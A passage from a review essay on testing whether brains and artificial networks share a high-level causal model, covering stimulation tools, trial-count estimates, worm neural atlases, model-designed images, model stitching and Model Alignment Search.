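3. *Were the mapping and the network fixed before the tested interventions?* Suppose a team silences a brain area, tries zeroing each of ten layers in a network, and reports the layer whose errors look most like the animal's. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of passing as a match by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 65%. The same worry applies to a fitted network whose parameters someone has adjusted to reproduce the very silencing experiment it is supposed to predict.

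4. *Did the results favour the shared model over a rival?* If a mouse licks when its reward-site cells fire, this fits a model in which they carry position and a model in which they carry the expectation of reward. The result supports both equally. Moving the reward would favour one over the other, provided that the researchers had worked out beforehand what each model predicts for the mouse and for the network.

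## What present tools can do to a brain and what a full test would need

The mouse experiments that recreated a recorded pattern of neural activity came close to setting one variable to one natural value. A full test of a shared high-level model would have to do this for every value of every variable, and for combinations of them, while the animal makes choices. Whether researchers could run such a test depends on how finely they can control neurons and how many trials an animal will complete.

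### Driving chosen cells in mice

Two-photon holographic optogenetics gives the finest control available. A spatial light modulator splits a laser beam into many spots and aims each one at a neuron. The neuron's light-sensitive protein responds only when it absorbs two low-energy photons at almost the same moment, which rarely happens outside the focus of the beam. According to the review *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*, most of these modulators take tens of milliseconds to switch between patterns of spots, and the fastest take about a millisecond.

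In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) describe a microscope that can stimulate neurons anywhere in a field 3.2 mm wide while recording thousands of others across several visual areas of a mouse. In their mapping experiments, each pattern drove 10 to 60 cells with ten 10-millisecond pulses. They also alternated between stimulating 35 cells in V1 and 35 in a second visual area, leaving 19 milliseconds between a pulse in one area and the next pulse in the other. A test that changes two variables together would need something like this if different areas carried them. Recording is much slower than stimulation, at 3 to 4.5 images per second.

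Light aimed at one cell also drives some of its neighbours. Abdeladim and colleagues measured how far they could move the spot of light before a cell's response fell by half. The region of effective stimulation was 23 to 38 micrometres wide and 35 to 77 micrometres deep, depending on the conditions. At a rough density of 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, that region contains one to six neurons. Targeting can be more precise in some preparations. In the mouse auditory cortex, *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* reports no effect on a cell when the light was focused 20 micrometres above or below it.

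Making the resulting activity look natural is harder. Abdeladim and colleagues trained a decoder to tell from a mouse's neural activity which of four orientations of stripes the mouse was seeing. They then removed the stripes, stimulated V1 neurons that all preferred one orientation, and tested whether the decoder could identify that orientation. It was right 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. Using only activity from areas downstream of V1, it was right 27.1% of the time. The stimulation passed some information about orientation to other areas, but by this measure the activity only faintly resembled the mouse's response to real stripes.

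Researchers can record the activity of far more neurons than they can control. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest recordings from mouse cortex cover about a million neurons and rely on proteins that glow when a neuron is active. The densest electrode probes, which detect individual spikes, record several thousand neurons at once. No method yet records every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

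### Electrodes and drugs in monkeys and patients

Monkeys can do the object-recognition tasks for which networks like those of Yamins and colleagues are models, but researchers usually have to stimulate their brains with electrodes. A current spreads in all directions, and a common formula puts the distance at which it directly drives neurons at

*r* = √(*I*/*k*),

where *I* is the current and *k* measures how hard the neurons are to excite. *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex* uses an average *k* of 1,292 microamperes (μA) per square millimetre. With this value, 20 μA reaches neurons within 124 micrometres and 80 μA reaches those within 249. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by eight. At the density assumed above, the number of neurons in range goes from about 800 to about 6,500.

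These figures are very uncertain. For a current of 40 μA, the formula gives 176 micrometres. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate of 400 micrometres for the same current, while *Extracellular Neural Microstimulation May Activate Much Larger Regions than Expected by Simulations* gives a rule of thumb of about one micrometre per microampere, or 40 micrometres. The largest of these three spheres has a thousand times the volume of the smallest. Differences in electrodes, pulses and tissue probably explain part of the disagreement.

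The neurons that a current activates also don't form a sphere around the electrode. Current excites passing nerve fibres as well as cell bodies, so it can drive a distant neuron and miss closer ones. The neurons it drives then excite or inhibit others. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, stimulated the motor cortex of three macaques through Utah arrays, which are small grids of about a hundred needle electrodes. Single pulses of 5 to 50 μA through one electrode evoked spikes in neurons all over the array within 12 milliseconds. Inhibition typically followed and lasted up to 150 milliseconds, which covers much of the time a monkey needs to recognise an object. In the motor-cortex maps, raising the current from 20 to 80 μA strengthened the responses but recruited few new distant sites. Responses extended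 no further than about 3 to 4 mm, roughly the length of the fibres that run sideways through the cortex.

Experimenters cannot correct for this spread simply by adjusting the amount of stimulation. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* (Wu, Ardeshirpour and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons' responses grew in proportion to the current until they levelled off, but depended nonlinearly on the pulse frequency. Adding a fixed amount to a group of network units is therefore only a rough counterpart to microstimulation.

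Drugs affect even more tissue. One microlitre of solution fills one cubic millimetre. If it spreads only through the gaps between cells, which make up roughly a fifth of brain tissue, it reaches five cubic millimetres of tissue and about half a million neurons before it diffuses any further. Silencing with light can be quicker and easier to confine, but when it works by exciting inhibitory neurons, as in Zatka-Haas and colleagues' experiments, those neurons suppress everything around them. Neither method can silence the cells that carry one value of a variable while sparing neighbours that carry another.

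A long test also needs electrodes that last. *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated the cortex of monkeys for four hours a day, five days a week, for six months. The tissue was considerably damaged afterwards, but the researchers could not detect any damage from the current beyond what the implants had caused. Six months of stimulation is therefore feasible, though an electrode may not be driving the same neurons at the end as it did at the beginning.

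People with implanted electrodes, unlike animals, can describe what the stimulation feels like. *Advanced neuroprosthetic electrode design optimized by electromagnetic finite element simulation* traces one line of this work from macaques in 2013 to human patients in 2016. The experimenters stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch, so that a prosthetic hand could produce sensations. But the electrodes are as coarse as those in monkeys, and surgeons place them where they might help the patient, which may be far from where the brain would represent the variable that a model proposes. The most precise tools work best in mice, but monkeys and people perform the tasks that most resemble what networks do.

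### How many trials a full test would take

Suppose a high-level model has one intermediate variable with eight values, such as the direction in which a pattern is moving. Each interchange intervention pairs the variable's value on a base input with a different value on a source input, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. An animal's choices vary from trial to trial, so each pair must be tested repeatedly. At 30 trials per pair, the test takes 1,680 stimulated trials. If the animal completes 250 of these in a session, the test takes seven sessions.

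Adding a second variable with eight values gives 64 combinations. The experimenter can move from each combination to any of the other 63. Of those moves, 14 change one variable and 49 change both. There are 4,032 possible moves in all.

| Variables with 8 values | Cases | Trials at 30 repeats | Sessions of 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1,680 | 7 |
| 2 | 4,032 | 120,960 | 484 |
| 3 | 261,632 | 7,848,960 | 31,396 |

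The 30 repeats and 250 trials are illustrative, and would change with a better-trained animal or a quicker task. But with these numbers and five sessions a week, testing two variables would take nearly two years, and testing three would take 120 years. Even 30 repeats would give only a rough estimate of how often the animal makes the predicted choice in a given case. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error after 30 trials is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 0.07, so the estimate would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

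Waiting for the animal to choose slows a test more than stimulating its neurons does. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from mouse motor cortex in which each trial had a 150-millisecond stimulus to 10 to 20 neurons and 600 milliseconds of recording. About 2,000 trials fitted into 25 minutes. At that pace, 120,960 trials would take about 25 hours. Researchers could therefore test part of a high-level model much faster if they didn't wait for the animal to respond, and instead checked whether setting one variable produces the predicted activity in the neurons that carry the next. They would still need behaviour to test the final step.

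Sampling reduces the number of trials needed much further. The experimenter can draw 400 of the possible interventions at random, try each one once, and count how often the animal makes the predicted choice. If the overall accuracy is near 0.8, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 0.02. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of possible interventions, so 400 trials give the same precision for three variables as for one. The trials would fit into two sessions, but it would be wiser to spread them over ten, because a shifted electrode affects every trial that day. The result should also be compared with the monkey's accuracy on ordinary trials. If it makes the expected choice on only 90% of those, 80% under stimulation is quite good.

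However, an average can hide a complete failure. Suppose that setting one of the two variables scrambles the other unless the experimenter sets both. The animal then makes the predicted choice in all 3,136 cases where both variables change and in none of the 896 where only one does. Its overall accuracy is 78%, which an experimenter could not distinguish from 80% with 400 trials. But the animal has failed every test of whether the two variables can change independently, which is the reason for putting two variables in the model. The experimenter would discover this by drawing 200 cases of each kind and reporting the results separately. Failures confined to fewer cases would be harder to find, since 400 trials leave at least nine-tenths of the 4,032 cases untested.

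These trials do not include the ones needed to find the mapping. Distributed alignment search depends on calculating how a slight change in the rotation would alter the output, and nobody can make that calculation through a living brain. Specifying a single direction in the activity of 100 recording sites takes 99 numbers. A decoder can suggest that direction from ordinary recordings, without stimulation, but the activity it finds may have no effect, as in the copying circuit. The experimenter must therefore use some stimulated trials to learn which activity matters, and cannot use them again in the test.

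Stimulated trials also need ordinary ones between them. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, the experimenters used a decoder to pick out neurons whose activity distinguished pushes from pulls, and stimulated them about two milliseconds after a movement passed a set force. They did this on only two of every six trials. At that proportion, a test of one variable that used 1,680 stimulated trials for the mapping and 400 for the test would need 6,240 trials in total. This is a serious but realistic project for one laboratory. An exhaustive test of two variables would be too large for one laboratory, even without counting the trials needed to find the mapping.

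### The worm as the most favourable case

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, compared with billions in a monkey's brain. Biologists have named each of the worm's neurons and can find the same one in other worms, which avoids much of the difficulty of matching cells between animals. The worm is transparent, and its neurons are close enough together for one microscope to image most of them. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* gives another reason to start small: nobody can cut a living brain into parts and scan them in parallel.

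In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, while recording the rest. They measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, about 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Pairs that did not meet this strict standard may still be connected, since many responded on some trials and not on others.

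The atlas shows how much intervention can add to anatomy. The team used the worm's wiring diagram, which has existed for decades, to simulate how each neuron would respond. The predictions were poor, even after the team adjusted the strengths and signs of the known connections to fit the data. Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that diffuse to cells they do not touch. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, the wiring diagram predicted the responses somewhat better, though still badly. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did.

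The atlas has two gaps as a test of causal abstraction. The researchers immobilised the worms, so they could not observe the behaviour that a high-level model would predict. For example, the neurons AVA and AVE are involved in crawling backwards, and stimulating one AVE neuron activated an AVA neuron. This fits a model in which they carry a command to reverse, but the experiment could not show whether the stimulation would make a worm reverse. The team also stimulated only one neuron at a time. The 188 neurons in the head form 17,578 possible pairs. At 30 seconds per trial and 40 minutes per worm, testing each pair once would take 220 worms, and testing each pair 30 times would take about 6,600. There are more than a million possible groups of three.

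In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Kording and 35 co-authors propose to fill the second gap by determining how each neuron's output depends on its inputs and current state. They argue that doing this reliably requires perturbing every input, and combinations of inputs, while observing all the outputs. This is still a plan. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise describe present methods as good enough to support such proposals, but do not report that anyone has carried one out.

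*Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans* (2021) suggests a way to reduce the number of tests. If the perturbations are small enough, the effects of perturbing larger groups of neurons follow from the effects of perturbing pairs, so an experimenter needs to test only pairs. In a simple model of the worm's neural activity, a few combinations of neurons strongly affected how the whole population fired together. Small perturbations also keep the animal close to its natural activity, but they may not be enough to move a variable from one value to another, which an interchange intervention has to do.

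Researchers have begun to run matching interventions on models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulated network of the neurons that control the worm's movement. Its creators stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and mapped the responses in the same form as the atlas of Randi and colleagues. The interventions on the real nervous system and the model correspond neuron by neuron and don't involve a high-level variable. The model also has the worm's own circuit built in, so agreement would not show that two independently formed systems had reached the same solution.

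### Choosing the most informative stimulations

If an experimenter can try only a small fraction of the possible interventions, it makes sense to use earlier results to choose the next ones. Statisticians call this active learning. Wagenmaker and colleagues wanted to predict how stimulating any group of neurons in mouse motor cortex would affect all the others. In one recording of 663 neurons, a full table of effects has 663 × 663 entries, or about 440,000. But the activity varied mostly along a few dozen directions, and a model that used only 35 predicted the activity about as well. A table built from 35 directions has about 45,000 free numbers, a tenth as many.

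Their method estimates the important directions from the trials so far, aims half of the next stimulations along them, and spreads the other half evenly in case the estimate is wrong. In simulations based on the mouse data, it needed as few as half the trials that random choice needed to reach a given accuracy. The team then used the method to order trials they had already collected. On some splits of the data it again needed as few as half the trials, but on the worst split it did no better than random choice.

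Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, chose stimulations by uncertainty. For each target and each neuron that might respond, their method keeps an estimate *p* of the probability of a response. After *S* responses in *T* trials, *p* = (1 + *S*)/(2 + *T*). The method then computes

(1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|) × (variance of the estimate),

adds the results over all the responding neurons, and picks the target with the largest total. A neuron that has responded on 5 of 10 trials has *p* = 0.5 and a score of about 0.019. One that has never responded in 10 has *p* = 0.08 and a score of about 0.001. The method therefore goes back to the first kind about twenty times as eagerly, since it has little left to learn about the second.

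They tested the approach on three zebrafish larvae, with 21 groups of target cells and 12 trials per group in each fish. One version also assumed that most targets affect few neurons. Using 5% of the trials, about 13 of 252, this version came closer than the rival methods to the map from the full data. It may still have been far from that map, and 13 trials cannot cover all 21 groups. As in the mouse study, they replayed stored data rather than choosing stimulations during a live experiment. Equipment for live experiments exists, and *A software platform for real-time and adaptive neuroscience experiments* describes software that analyses a fish's neural activity as it arrives and directs the laser accordingly.

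Both methods estimate how stimulation affects other neurons, which would help with finding a mapping. Testing a shared model requires a different rule for choosing trials, because the most useful intervention is the one for which the model's prediction of the animal's choice differs most from its best rival's. For the pairs task, that would mean trying only the swaps that change the comparing circuit's answer but not the copying circuit's. Trials chosen this way give a misleading estimate of overall accuracy because they overrepresent difficult cases. To estimate overall accuracy, an experimenter would also need to set aside some interventions drawn at random.

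### Limits of engineering, ethics and principle

Many of the obstacles so far are engineering problems. Light heats and damages tissue, currents spread, and cameras are slower than spikes. All of this can improve, and some of it already has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neural recording capacity, which combines the number of neurons and the sampling speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Learning is a more awkward problem for a long experiment. Shahbazi and colleagues found that macaques can learn to report light pulses delivered to IT, so an animal that receives thousands of stimulations may learn to treat them as signals in their own right, in which case the test would have changed the brain under study.

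Ethical limits would remain even with much better equipment. An implant damages the cortex around it, and two years of daily sessions is a heavy burden on a monkey when the aim is to test one model with two variables. Surgeons will not put electrodes in a healthy person's brain to compare it with a network, so human studies must rely on patients who need the operation anyway and can spare a few hours. Better designs also help, because an experiment with 400 trials instead of 120,960 is quicker and easier to justify.

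Other limits would remain even with perfect tools. A researcher can reset a network and run it again on the same input with one change, but cannot return a brain to an earlier state, so the stimulated and unstimulated trials always differ in more than the stimulation. Even in the worm, Randi and colleagues found that the response of one neuron to another could vary in size, timing and sign from trial to trial and animal to animal. A test on a brain therefore has to assume that the unwanted differences average out over many trials.

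Complete control over a brain would also leave the choice of model open. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) repeats the observation that we can simulate an artificial network completely, yet most machine-learning researchers would admit that they do not understand it. Similarly, neuroscientists with perfect tools could carry out any intervention on a brain, but they would still have to propose a high-level model and decide which mappings to allow.

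## Model-made images and brain activity fed into networks

Because electrodes, drugs and lasers control neurons coarsely, several research groups have looked for interventions that don't require them. One method uses a network to design a picture that should produce a chosen response in an animal's brain. Another records the brain's response to a picture and puts it into a network in place of one of the network's layers. The first method sets the brain's input and the second sets a layer of the network, so neither sets the same internal variable in both systems, as matched interventions must. A newer method exchanges activity between two systems in both directions, and it would come much closer to a matched intervention if one of the systems were a brain.

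### Pictures that drive chosen neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to design images for V4, one of the areas that feed IT cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their recordings, describes the set-up. Three macaques saw 640 greyscale pictures, each with one of 64 objects on a random natural background. The researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared and averaged the counts over 31 to 51 showings. For each recording site, they built an encoding model from AlexNet's activations to predict the site's response to any image.

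Bashivan and colleagues then held the model fixed and adjusted an image's pixels until the model predicted the response they wanted. Some images were meant to drive a single site as strongly as possible. Others were meant to excite one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet, which is harder when the sites respond to overlapping parts of the scene. The researchers report that the first kind drove targeted sites to higher rates than the natural pictures had. The second kind gave them more independent control over the sites than anyone had achieved before, even where the sites overlapped, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect".

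Adjusting an image to change a neuron's predicted response tests an encoding model more severely than predicting responses to more photographs. In the earlier example of four pictures, shape and texture always changed together, so a shape unit predicted a texture neuron perfectly. If researchers then adjust an image to raise the predicted response from 0 to 3, they change its shape value but may leave its texture unchanged. In that case the neuron's response stays at 0, and the researchers would discover the model's mistake even if they had never suspected that texture mattered.

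### Equal scores, unequal control

In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), Hamblin, Fel and colleagues introduced a way to design images by starting from an ordinary photograph and strengthening a chosen feature while keeping the picture close to the original. The method has to change the picture in small steps, because step sizes that work when starting from random noise can move it far from the photograph early on, and later steps may never bring it back.

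Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, used this method to compare two versions of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, that had nearly the same similarity score. One version had ordinary training, while the other had adversarial training, in which a network must correctly classify pictures that have been slightly altered to fool it. The researchers recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted an encoding model from each network to the responses to 800 photographs. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

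*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, describes an experiment on the five most reliable sites in a monkey. For each site, the researchers chose 10 photographs and used each network to make 11 versions of each photograph, ranging from ones that should suppress the site's response to ones that should enhance it. The same monkey saw the resulting 110 images per site for each network the next day, and the researchers correlated the intended response levels with the actual responses.

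| | Images from the adversarially trained network | Images from the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

For the first monkey, the squared correlations are about 73% and 22%, so the intended level explained over three times as much of the variation with one network as with the other. The adversarially trained network appeared to change mostly the contours of faces, while the standard one appeared to change textures such as hair and fur.

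Ten hand-picked sites and two networks provide limited evidence, but Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same outcome from a larger experiment with five macaques, ten networks and three areas (V3, V4 and the front part of IT). All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones again gave the most reliable control, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

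It is harder to tell whether the other networks failed because of their features or the mapping, since Wang fitted every network with ridge regression. A standard network might do better with the sparse, positive regression that picked out different units in the FFA demonstration. Prince, Wang and colleagues list the type of regression among the things they want to vary next.

Designed images are also practical, because an animal only has to look at them. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) fitted a model of an IT population using 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, each shown to a monkey twice in one session. By comparison, the estimates for a full test of a high-level model assumed 250 choices per session.

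### Pictures on which models disagree

A researcher can use two models to generate an image on which they disagree, instead of using one model to generate images that drive a neuron. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte call such images controversial stimuli and review this approach in *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute* (2026). According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), the review connects these stimuli to Bayesian optimal experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments by how much their results should change our beliefs.

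Images on which two models disagree are useful because a single person's response can strongly favour one model over the other. If both models predict with 99% confidence that people will read an ordinary handwritten 3 as a 3, their relative odds don't change when someone does. But if the first model predicts that 95% of people will read an ambiguous image as a 3 and the second predicts only 5%, one person who reads it as a 3 multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 19.

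In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models of the Brain?*, Kriegeskorte describes an experiment using images designed to make models disagree. Golan made these images for every pair of models and every pair of digits, so that, for example, one model classified an image as a 7 with near certainty and the other classified it as a 3 with near certainty. Some models recognised digits only by the features that distinguish them. Others also contained a fuller representation of what each digit can look like, which they could use to generate examples. The first kind could not explain how people read the ambiguous images, and Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision combines the two methods.

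Both models may be wrong, for example if people see no digit in the image. Kriegeskorte reports that his group usually finds all current models wrong, though some are less wrong than others. Prince, Wang and colleagues ran the neural version of this test. They made images for which one of their two networks predicted strong firing in IT and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

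### Why the input is not enough

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* suggests that researchers could get causal evidence by using designed images to control activity in one visual area and measuring the effect on another. Such images do show that a particular change to the input causes a particular response in V4. But if an image raises V4 activity and IT activity changes too, V4 may not be the cause, because the image also changes activity in V2, which sends signals to IT. The image therefore does not meet Woodward's requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable of interest.

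The inference would be stronger if the images changed activity at one V4 site but not at the other recorded sites. They could still affect unrecorded neurons, because an electrode array misses most of the neurons in V4 and all of those in V2.

The comparing and copying circuits for the pairs task show that even perfect control through the input can leave a causal role undecided. An experimenter can set B1 or D1 to either value by choosing the items, but no choice of items will reveal that only B1 affects the answer. There is also no controversial stimulus for these circuits, because both give the same answer to every input.

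Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, point out that driving a site beyond its usual maximum may take the neuron outside the levels at which it does its normal work, and that Bashivan and colleagues did not trace how the activity affected later areas or any choice. The range of levels used in feature accentuation partly answers the first objection, since most of them can lie within what photographs evoke. The second objection applies to all the image experiments on neurons described here.

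### Running a network on brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, worked from the other end. If V4 does the same job as some middle layer of a network, they reasoned, then V4 activity should be able to stand in for that layer. Given the activity of a monkey that is looking at a car, the network should answer "car" without receiving any picture. They tested this with VGG-16, a feedforward network trained on photographs, as follows:

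1. They gave the network the pictures that a person or monkey had seen and recorded the activations in one layer.
2. Using seven-eighths of the pictures, they learned a linear map *W* from the brain's responses to that layer's activations, by minimising the squared error.
3. For each remaining picture, they multiplied the brain's response *r* by *W*, put the result in the layer, and ran only the layers after it.
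4. They scored the network's output, and repeated the procedure until every eighth had served as the test set.

If *g* is the network up to the chosen layer and *g*′ is the rest, the network normally computes *g*′(*g*(picture)), but here it computed *g*′(*Wr*). An encoding model maps in the opposite direction, from network to brain, and its score rises for predicting any brain activity, whether or not that activity helps the brain recognise the object. Sexton and Love's score depends only on whether the activity drives the network to the right output.

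| Dataset | Responses | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD5000 | Functional MRI of three people | 1,916 from 958 categories |
| Generic Object Decoding | Functional MRI | 1,200 from 150 categories |
| Macaque recordings | Spikes in V4 and IT of two monkeys | 3,200 of 64 objects |

For the scans, the researchers measured how well the network separated each pair of categories. For horses and cars, for instance, this is the chance that the network gives "horse" a higher score for a picture of a horse than for a picture of a car, so guessing would give 0.5. The objects in the macaque pictures did not fit the network's categories, so the researchers compared the network's scores when it ran on brain activity with its scores for the picture itself. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of scores are identical.

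In all three datasets, activity from every region, even V1 in the scans, drove the network best when fed into a late layer. But when the researchers applied an ordinary encoding model to the same macaque recordings, they found the familiar order, with V4 matching earlier layers than IT. The map also worked for categories left out of the fitting, so a map fitted without any horses could still lead the network to "horse".

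To explain the result, Sexton and Love propose that IT works out the category and sends it back to earlier areas. Most V4 activity would still follow the details of the picture, which is what an encoding model picks up, but a small part would carry the category. They tested this by applying Granger causality to the macaque recordings in 10-millisecond steps. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. At first, V4 led IT in raw spike counts, but IT led V4 in the ability to drive the network. Later in the response, each area Granger-caused the other on both measures.

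Granger causality only tests whether one signal helps predict another, so a third area whose signals reached IT before V4 could produce the same pattern. Silencing IT while recording from V4 would directly test whether IT influences V4.

Late layers may also have done best simply because the recordings were too coarse to supply the detail an early layer holds about the picture, while a late layer needs little more than the category. Sexton and Love reply that any claim of correspondence requires good data, and that errors do not build up from layer to layer, because the network removed added noise instead of amplifying it. They also put a compressed version of the pictures through the same procedure, and the network performed best when this was fed into its earliest layers. So the method is not biased towards late layers when the data are rich enough. This test does not show whether scans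 of V1 are rich enough. If they are not, a poor match with an early layer reflects the limits of the scans and is not evidence against the correspondence.

### A learned map can do too much

Model stitching feeds one system's activity into another through a learned map. Researchers who use it on pairs of artificial networks have found that it succeeds too easily, and *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) recounts the main objections. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu (2022) found that activity from late layers could drive another network no matter how far those layers were from the layer that received it. Success therefore doesn't show that two layers are at the same stage of a computation.

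The small network for the pairs task illustrates the problem. Its first layer, *h*1 to *h*4, carries the judgements about the two pairs. Suppose the other system contains only the final answer C, and the map sets *h*1 to 1 − C and the other three units to 0. When C is 1, all four units are 0 and the network outputs "match". When C is 0, *h*1 is 1, which indicates that the first pair differs, and the network outputs "no match". The network is right on all 16 inputs, although the system supplying the activity contains no judgement about either pair. When only the second pair differs, the map sets the first layer to indicate, wrongly, that the first pair does.

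Sexton and Love's main analysis is less vulnerable to this problem than the example suggests, because they fitted their map to the layer's actual activations, whereas I chose mine for the answers it gives. Over the 16 inputs in the example, each of the four units is active a quarter of the time whether C is 0 or 1, so the best map from C fitted their way sets every unit to 0.25. Then *p* and *q* are both 0.5, and the network always answers "match", which is right only half the time.

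This protection weakens in late layers. If the category largely determines a layer's activations, a brain area that carries only the category can predict them well enough to run the rest of the network. That is enough to explain why activity from so many regions works when fed into late layers. Sexton and Love's experiment is good evidence that all these regions carry information about the category in a form the network can use, but much weaker evidence that any of them performs the same computation as a late layer.

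Replacing a whole layer also cannot test for any particular variable, because a perfect replacement will give the right answer however the layer organises its information. Testing for a variable such as B1 requires replacing only the part of the activity that carries it.

### Exchange in both directions

Grant's method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), does this for two networks at once. It extends distributed alignment search by learning a rotation for each network, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, which may also rescale the activity by a constant. After rotation, the first few coordinates of each network make up a shared part, *s*, and the others a remainder, *e*:

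*Q*₁*h*₁ = (*s*₁, *e*₁), *Q*₂*h*₂ = (*s*₂, *e*₂).

The experimenter sends information from the second network to the first by replacing *s*₁ with *s*₂ and rotating back, which gives the first network the activity *Q*₁⁻¹(*s*₂, *e*₁). Suppose each network counts items and then produces one response per item. If the first has seen three items and the second five, the first should now produce five responses.

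Training adjusts both rotations until such exchanges have the expected effect in both directions between the networks, and between two runs of the same network. The exchanges within a network help keep irrelevant activity out of the shared part. Grant reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of whichever direction does worst, so two networks cannot score well if exchanges work in only one direction. Comparing ten networks takes ten rotations, whereas mapping each network separately to every other would take 90 maps.

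Most of the experiments used counting tasks with up to 20 items. Two recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights could exchange counts using as few as four shared dimensions out of 128. Stitching was nearly perfect with a map of only two dimensions, which suggests that stitching needed to reproduce less of what the receiving network normally does.

The exchange worked poorly, however, between a recurrent network and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, even though RSA and CKA scores for their internal states were fairly high. Earlier work had shown that transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at every step, so a new count placed in one state has little effect. In this case, the exchange detected a difference in how the networks work that the similarity scores missed.

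Grant also compared networks trained to reproduce the count, to round it to the nearest multiple of three, or to give its remainder after division by four. Distributed alignment search found a single variable representing number in each network. Exchanging this variable worked less well between networks trained on different tasks, so these networks seem to encode numbers differently.

This last result shows how MAS differs from the definition of a shared high-level model, which allows the two systems to have completely different mappings. MAS also requires their activity to be interchangeable after a rotation and a change of scale. Two networks could both keep a count, respond correctly whenever an experimenter changes it, and still fail MAS. In its basic form, MAS is also less specific than a test of a high-level model, because it exchanges everything relevant to behaviour without specifying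 any variables.

Researchers can usually record brain activity but not set it. Grant simulated this by treating one of two artificial networks as inaccessible and leaving out every exchange into it during training. Training on behaviour alone then gave rotations that worked badly for exchanges into that network. The remedy is a counterfactual latent objective. Before each exchange, the method works out which values the variables should have afterwards and finds a recorded moment when the inaccessible system had those values. It then penalises the distance between that recorded activity and the activity the exchange would produce. For instance, if the exchange should leave the system with a count of five, the resulting activity should resemble activity recorded at a count of five.

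With this objective, exchanges into the inaccessible network worked better than with either of two stitching methods, and exchanges out of it worked about as well as with full access. Grant could check this because the network was actually accessible and was only treated as inaccessible. *Model Alignment Search* includes no test on brain recordings, which Grant leaves to future work.

The proposed procedure for a brain is to record first, learn the rotations from the recordings, and stimulate only to check them. In the earlier estimate for one variable with eight values, this would remove the 1,680 stimulated trials for finding the mapping and leave the 400 for testing it. With two stimulated trials in every six, the total would fall from 6,240 trials to 1,200. If the recordings led the experimenter to activity with no effect, like D1 in the copying circuit, the 400 trials would reveal the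 mistake, but finding the activity that does have an effect would then take more stimulation.

### Control and explanation

Grujičić and Illari accept that the experiments of Bashivan and colleagues and of Sexton and Love go beyond similarity scores and improve prediction and control, but they deny that either has yet produced an explanation of object recognition. An example from The Transmitter illustrates the difference between control and explanation. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels, but a doctor could use it to control the symptoms without knowing anything about dopamine.

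Grujičić and Illari's main argument is about where each operation takes place. They say that to explain a mechanism, researchers must divide it into parts, divide its work into operations, and assign the operations to the parts. Bashivan and colleagues used a network's counterpart to V4 to control V4, following the usual practice of assigning early layers to early areas and late layers to late ones. Sexton and Love assigned late layers to every area. Both teams used linear maps and both intervened, but their assignments are incompatible, so the evidence does not settle what the mechanism is. Grujičić and Illari suggest building networks with an explicit hypothesis about which layer stands for which area, instead of looking for the correspondence after training.

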